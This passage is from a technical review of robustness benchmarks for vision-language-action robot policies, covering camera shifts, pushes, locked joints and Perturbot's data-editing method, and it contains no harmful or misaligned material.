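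In LIBERO-CTRL, Sawada and Kasahara found that failures on the separate tests tend to overlap. For five of their six policies, more configurations passed all six tests than expected from multiplying the six pass rates. For OpenVLA-OFT at the mildest disturbance strength, the difference was 4.6 percentage points.

But passing every separate test didn't guarantee passing the combined test. The model VLA-JEPA failed 13% of the mildest combined tests, and in three quarters of those failures it had passed all six separate tests from the same configuration. At medium strength, its combined success rate was 11 points below the share of configurations in which it passed every separate test. These two figures differed by more than chance would explain in 10 of the 18 pairings of policy and strength.

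Separate scores can therefore give a rough idea of the combined score for some policies, but they can't replace a combined test. They are most informative when one disturbance alone is enough to make the policy fail. For example, a very small model called PredVLA almost always failed when the instruction was reworded, so its combined success rate was never above about 1%.

### Pushes and damaged joints

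Unlike these three benchmarks, *Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) pushes the robot while it works. It tests three VLAs that steer a simulated robot as it follows a person. At the highest disturbance strength, Uni-NaVid lost 66% of its undisturbed success rate under a steady drift in one direction and 36% under gusts of the same strength in varying directions. When the robot tended to veer to one side, OmTrackVLA lost 80% but LightNav-0 lost only 7%.

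All three did worst when a sudden rotation took the person out of view, which cut their success rates by 81% to 95%. The researchers could read the direction of large rotations from the models' internal signals, but it had little effect on how the robot turned next. When a script given the direction took control, it found the person again more often, using only the robot's normal movements. So the models hadn't learned to use the direction information to recover, even though the robot could make the necessary movements.

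Damage to the robot can also put it in unfamiliar states. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked one joint at a time in a simulated seven-joint arm. The average success rate of π0.5 fell from 96.6% to 48.4%. Part of this drop was unavoidable because locking one particular joint made many tasks impossible. In another test, they unlocked the joint partway through. The longer it had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task, even though the arm now worked normally. This is most likely because the arm had moved further from the states in the demonstrations.

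### What the scores reveal about training

These benchmarks vary only the deployment conditions, while the models differ in design, size and training data. Sawada and Kasahara warn against attributing differences in robustness to any one of these factors. CogACT's lead over AVA-VLA is therefore not evidence about which disturbances in the demonstrations help or harm a VLA.

LIBERO-RIG allows a closer comparison of one pair of models. OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT but received further training on disturbed versions of the LIBERO tasks, including changes to the main camera. Their undisturbed success rates are almost equal, at 97.0% and 96.6%. The table gives their average success rates over the five disturbance levels.

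| Fault | Changes the images directly | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main camera moved | Yes | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Main camera turned | Yes | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Wrist camera moved and turned | Yes | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Movements rotated by miscalibration | No | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Movements too large or too small | No | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Wrong control rate | No | 66.1% | 65.3% |

The extra training helped with disturbances to the main camera, but not with faults that leave the images unchanged. The training had not varied the wrist camera, and OFT-Plus did no better than OpenVLA-OFT when that camera moved, even though this changes the images.

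Cui and colleagues got a similar result when they trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with randomly placed cameras. The model performed better under camera changes on some tasks but no better under faults in the robot's motion, and its success rate on long tasks without disturbances fell to 69%. Adding more long demonstrations raised that rate to 85% but erased most of the gains with moved cameras.

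Training against one motion fault may not help with another, though protection can carry over between related faults. Jo and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 trained with RobustVLA, a method that prepares a policy for errors in its commands. With a locked joint, it succeeded 47.5% of the time, about as often as the original π0.5. The researchers then built J-PARC, a small add-on network that corrects the policy's commands based on how the joints have recently moved. They trained it only on locked joints, where it raised average success from 48.4% to 55.2%. It also raised success under the highest joint friction, a fault it had not been trained on, from 55.1% to 59.2%.

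Zlotnikov and colleagues gave Uni-NaVid extra training aimed at the weaknesses they had found, using 1.7% as much data as its original training. Its success rate after losing sight of the person rose by 5 to 22 percentage points, depending on the version and the test, and its success rate in undisturbed runs did not fall. Because this comparison starts from a single model, it is better evidence about the effect of training than a ranking of unrelated models.

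### Perturbot

Ordinary demonstrations can teach a policy to rely on cues that fail in deployment. If the gripper always holds something after it closes, a policy can learn to lift whenever it closes, without checking the images. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbot*, tried to break such habits by changing the training data for π0.5 in three ways:

1. They edited an extra object into the wrist camera's images, away from the path to the target, and kept the recorded action.
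2. They added detailed descriptions of each movement, such as which hand closes on which mug.
3. They added recordings of random movements and failed attempts, with labels that described what the robot actually did.

Each policy controlled a real two-armed robot that had to place a named object in a named container. All were tested on the same 50 arrangements, none of which appeared in training. Ordinary training on the demonstrations gave a success rate of 42%, compared with 84% for Perturbot. Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations gave 48%, and adding generic image noise gave 44%, so neither more data nor generic noise alone explains the gain.

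In separate trials that targeted these errors directly, Perturbot reduced how often the robot reached for a distracting object from 68% to 20%, and how often it lifted its gripper after closing it on nothing from 82% to 24%. Removing the wrist camera made the robot even less likely to reach for the distracting object, at 12%, but lowered success on the main task to 26%. A policy can therefore become less sensitive to a disturbance by losing information it needs.

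In simulation, Perturbot also helped when the policy trained only on tidy scenes and then ran in scenes with random clutter, lighting, textures and table heights. The policy succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with a published 46.0% for π0.5. With the same training but without the edited wrist images, it succeeded 49.8% of the time, which suggests that those images contributed much of the gain.

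Liu and colleagues also propose GroundFscore, a test that needs no rollouts. It checks whether a policy keeps its action when an irrelevant part of the input changes, and changes its action correctly when a relevant part does. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with success on the trials that targeted these habits, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. It may therefore reveal weaknesses that don't show up in the error on held-out demonstrations, although the evidence comes from one task and one type of model.

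The reported tests don't cover delayed commands, faulty motors, miscalibration or pushes. Perturbot also lacks the main benefit of noise injection, which is that the expert demonstrates corrections. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that relabelling a failed attempt can't create a recovery that nobody recorded. A policy trained on such data might learn not to lift an empty gripper without learning to open it and try again.
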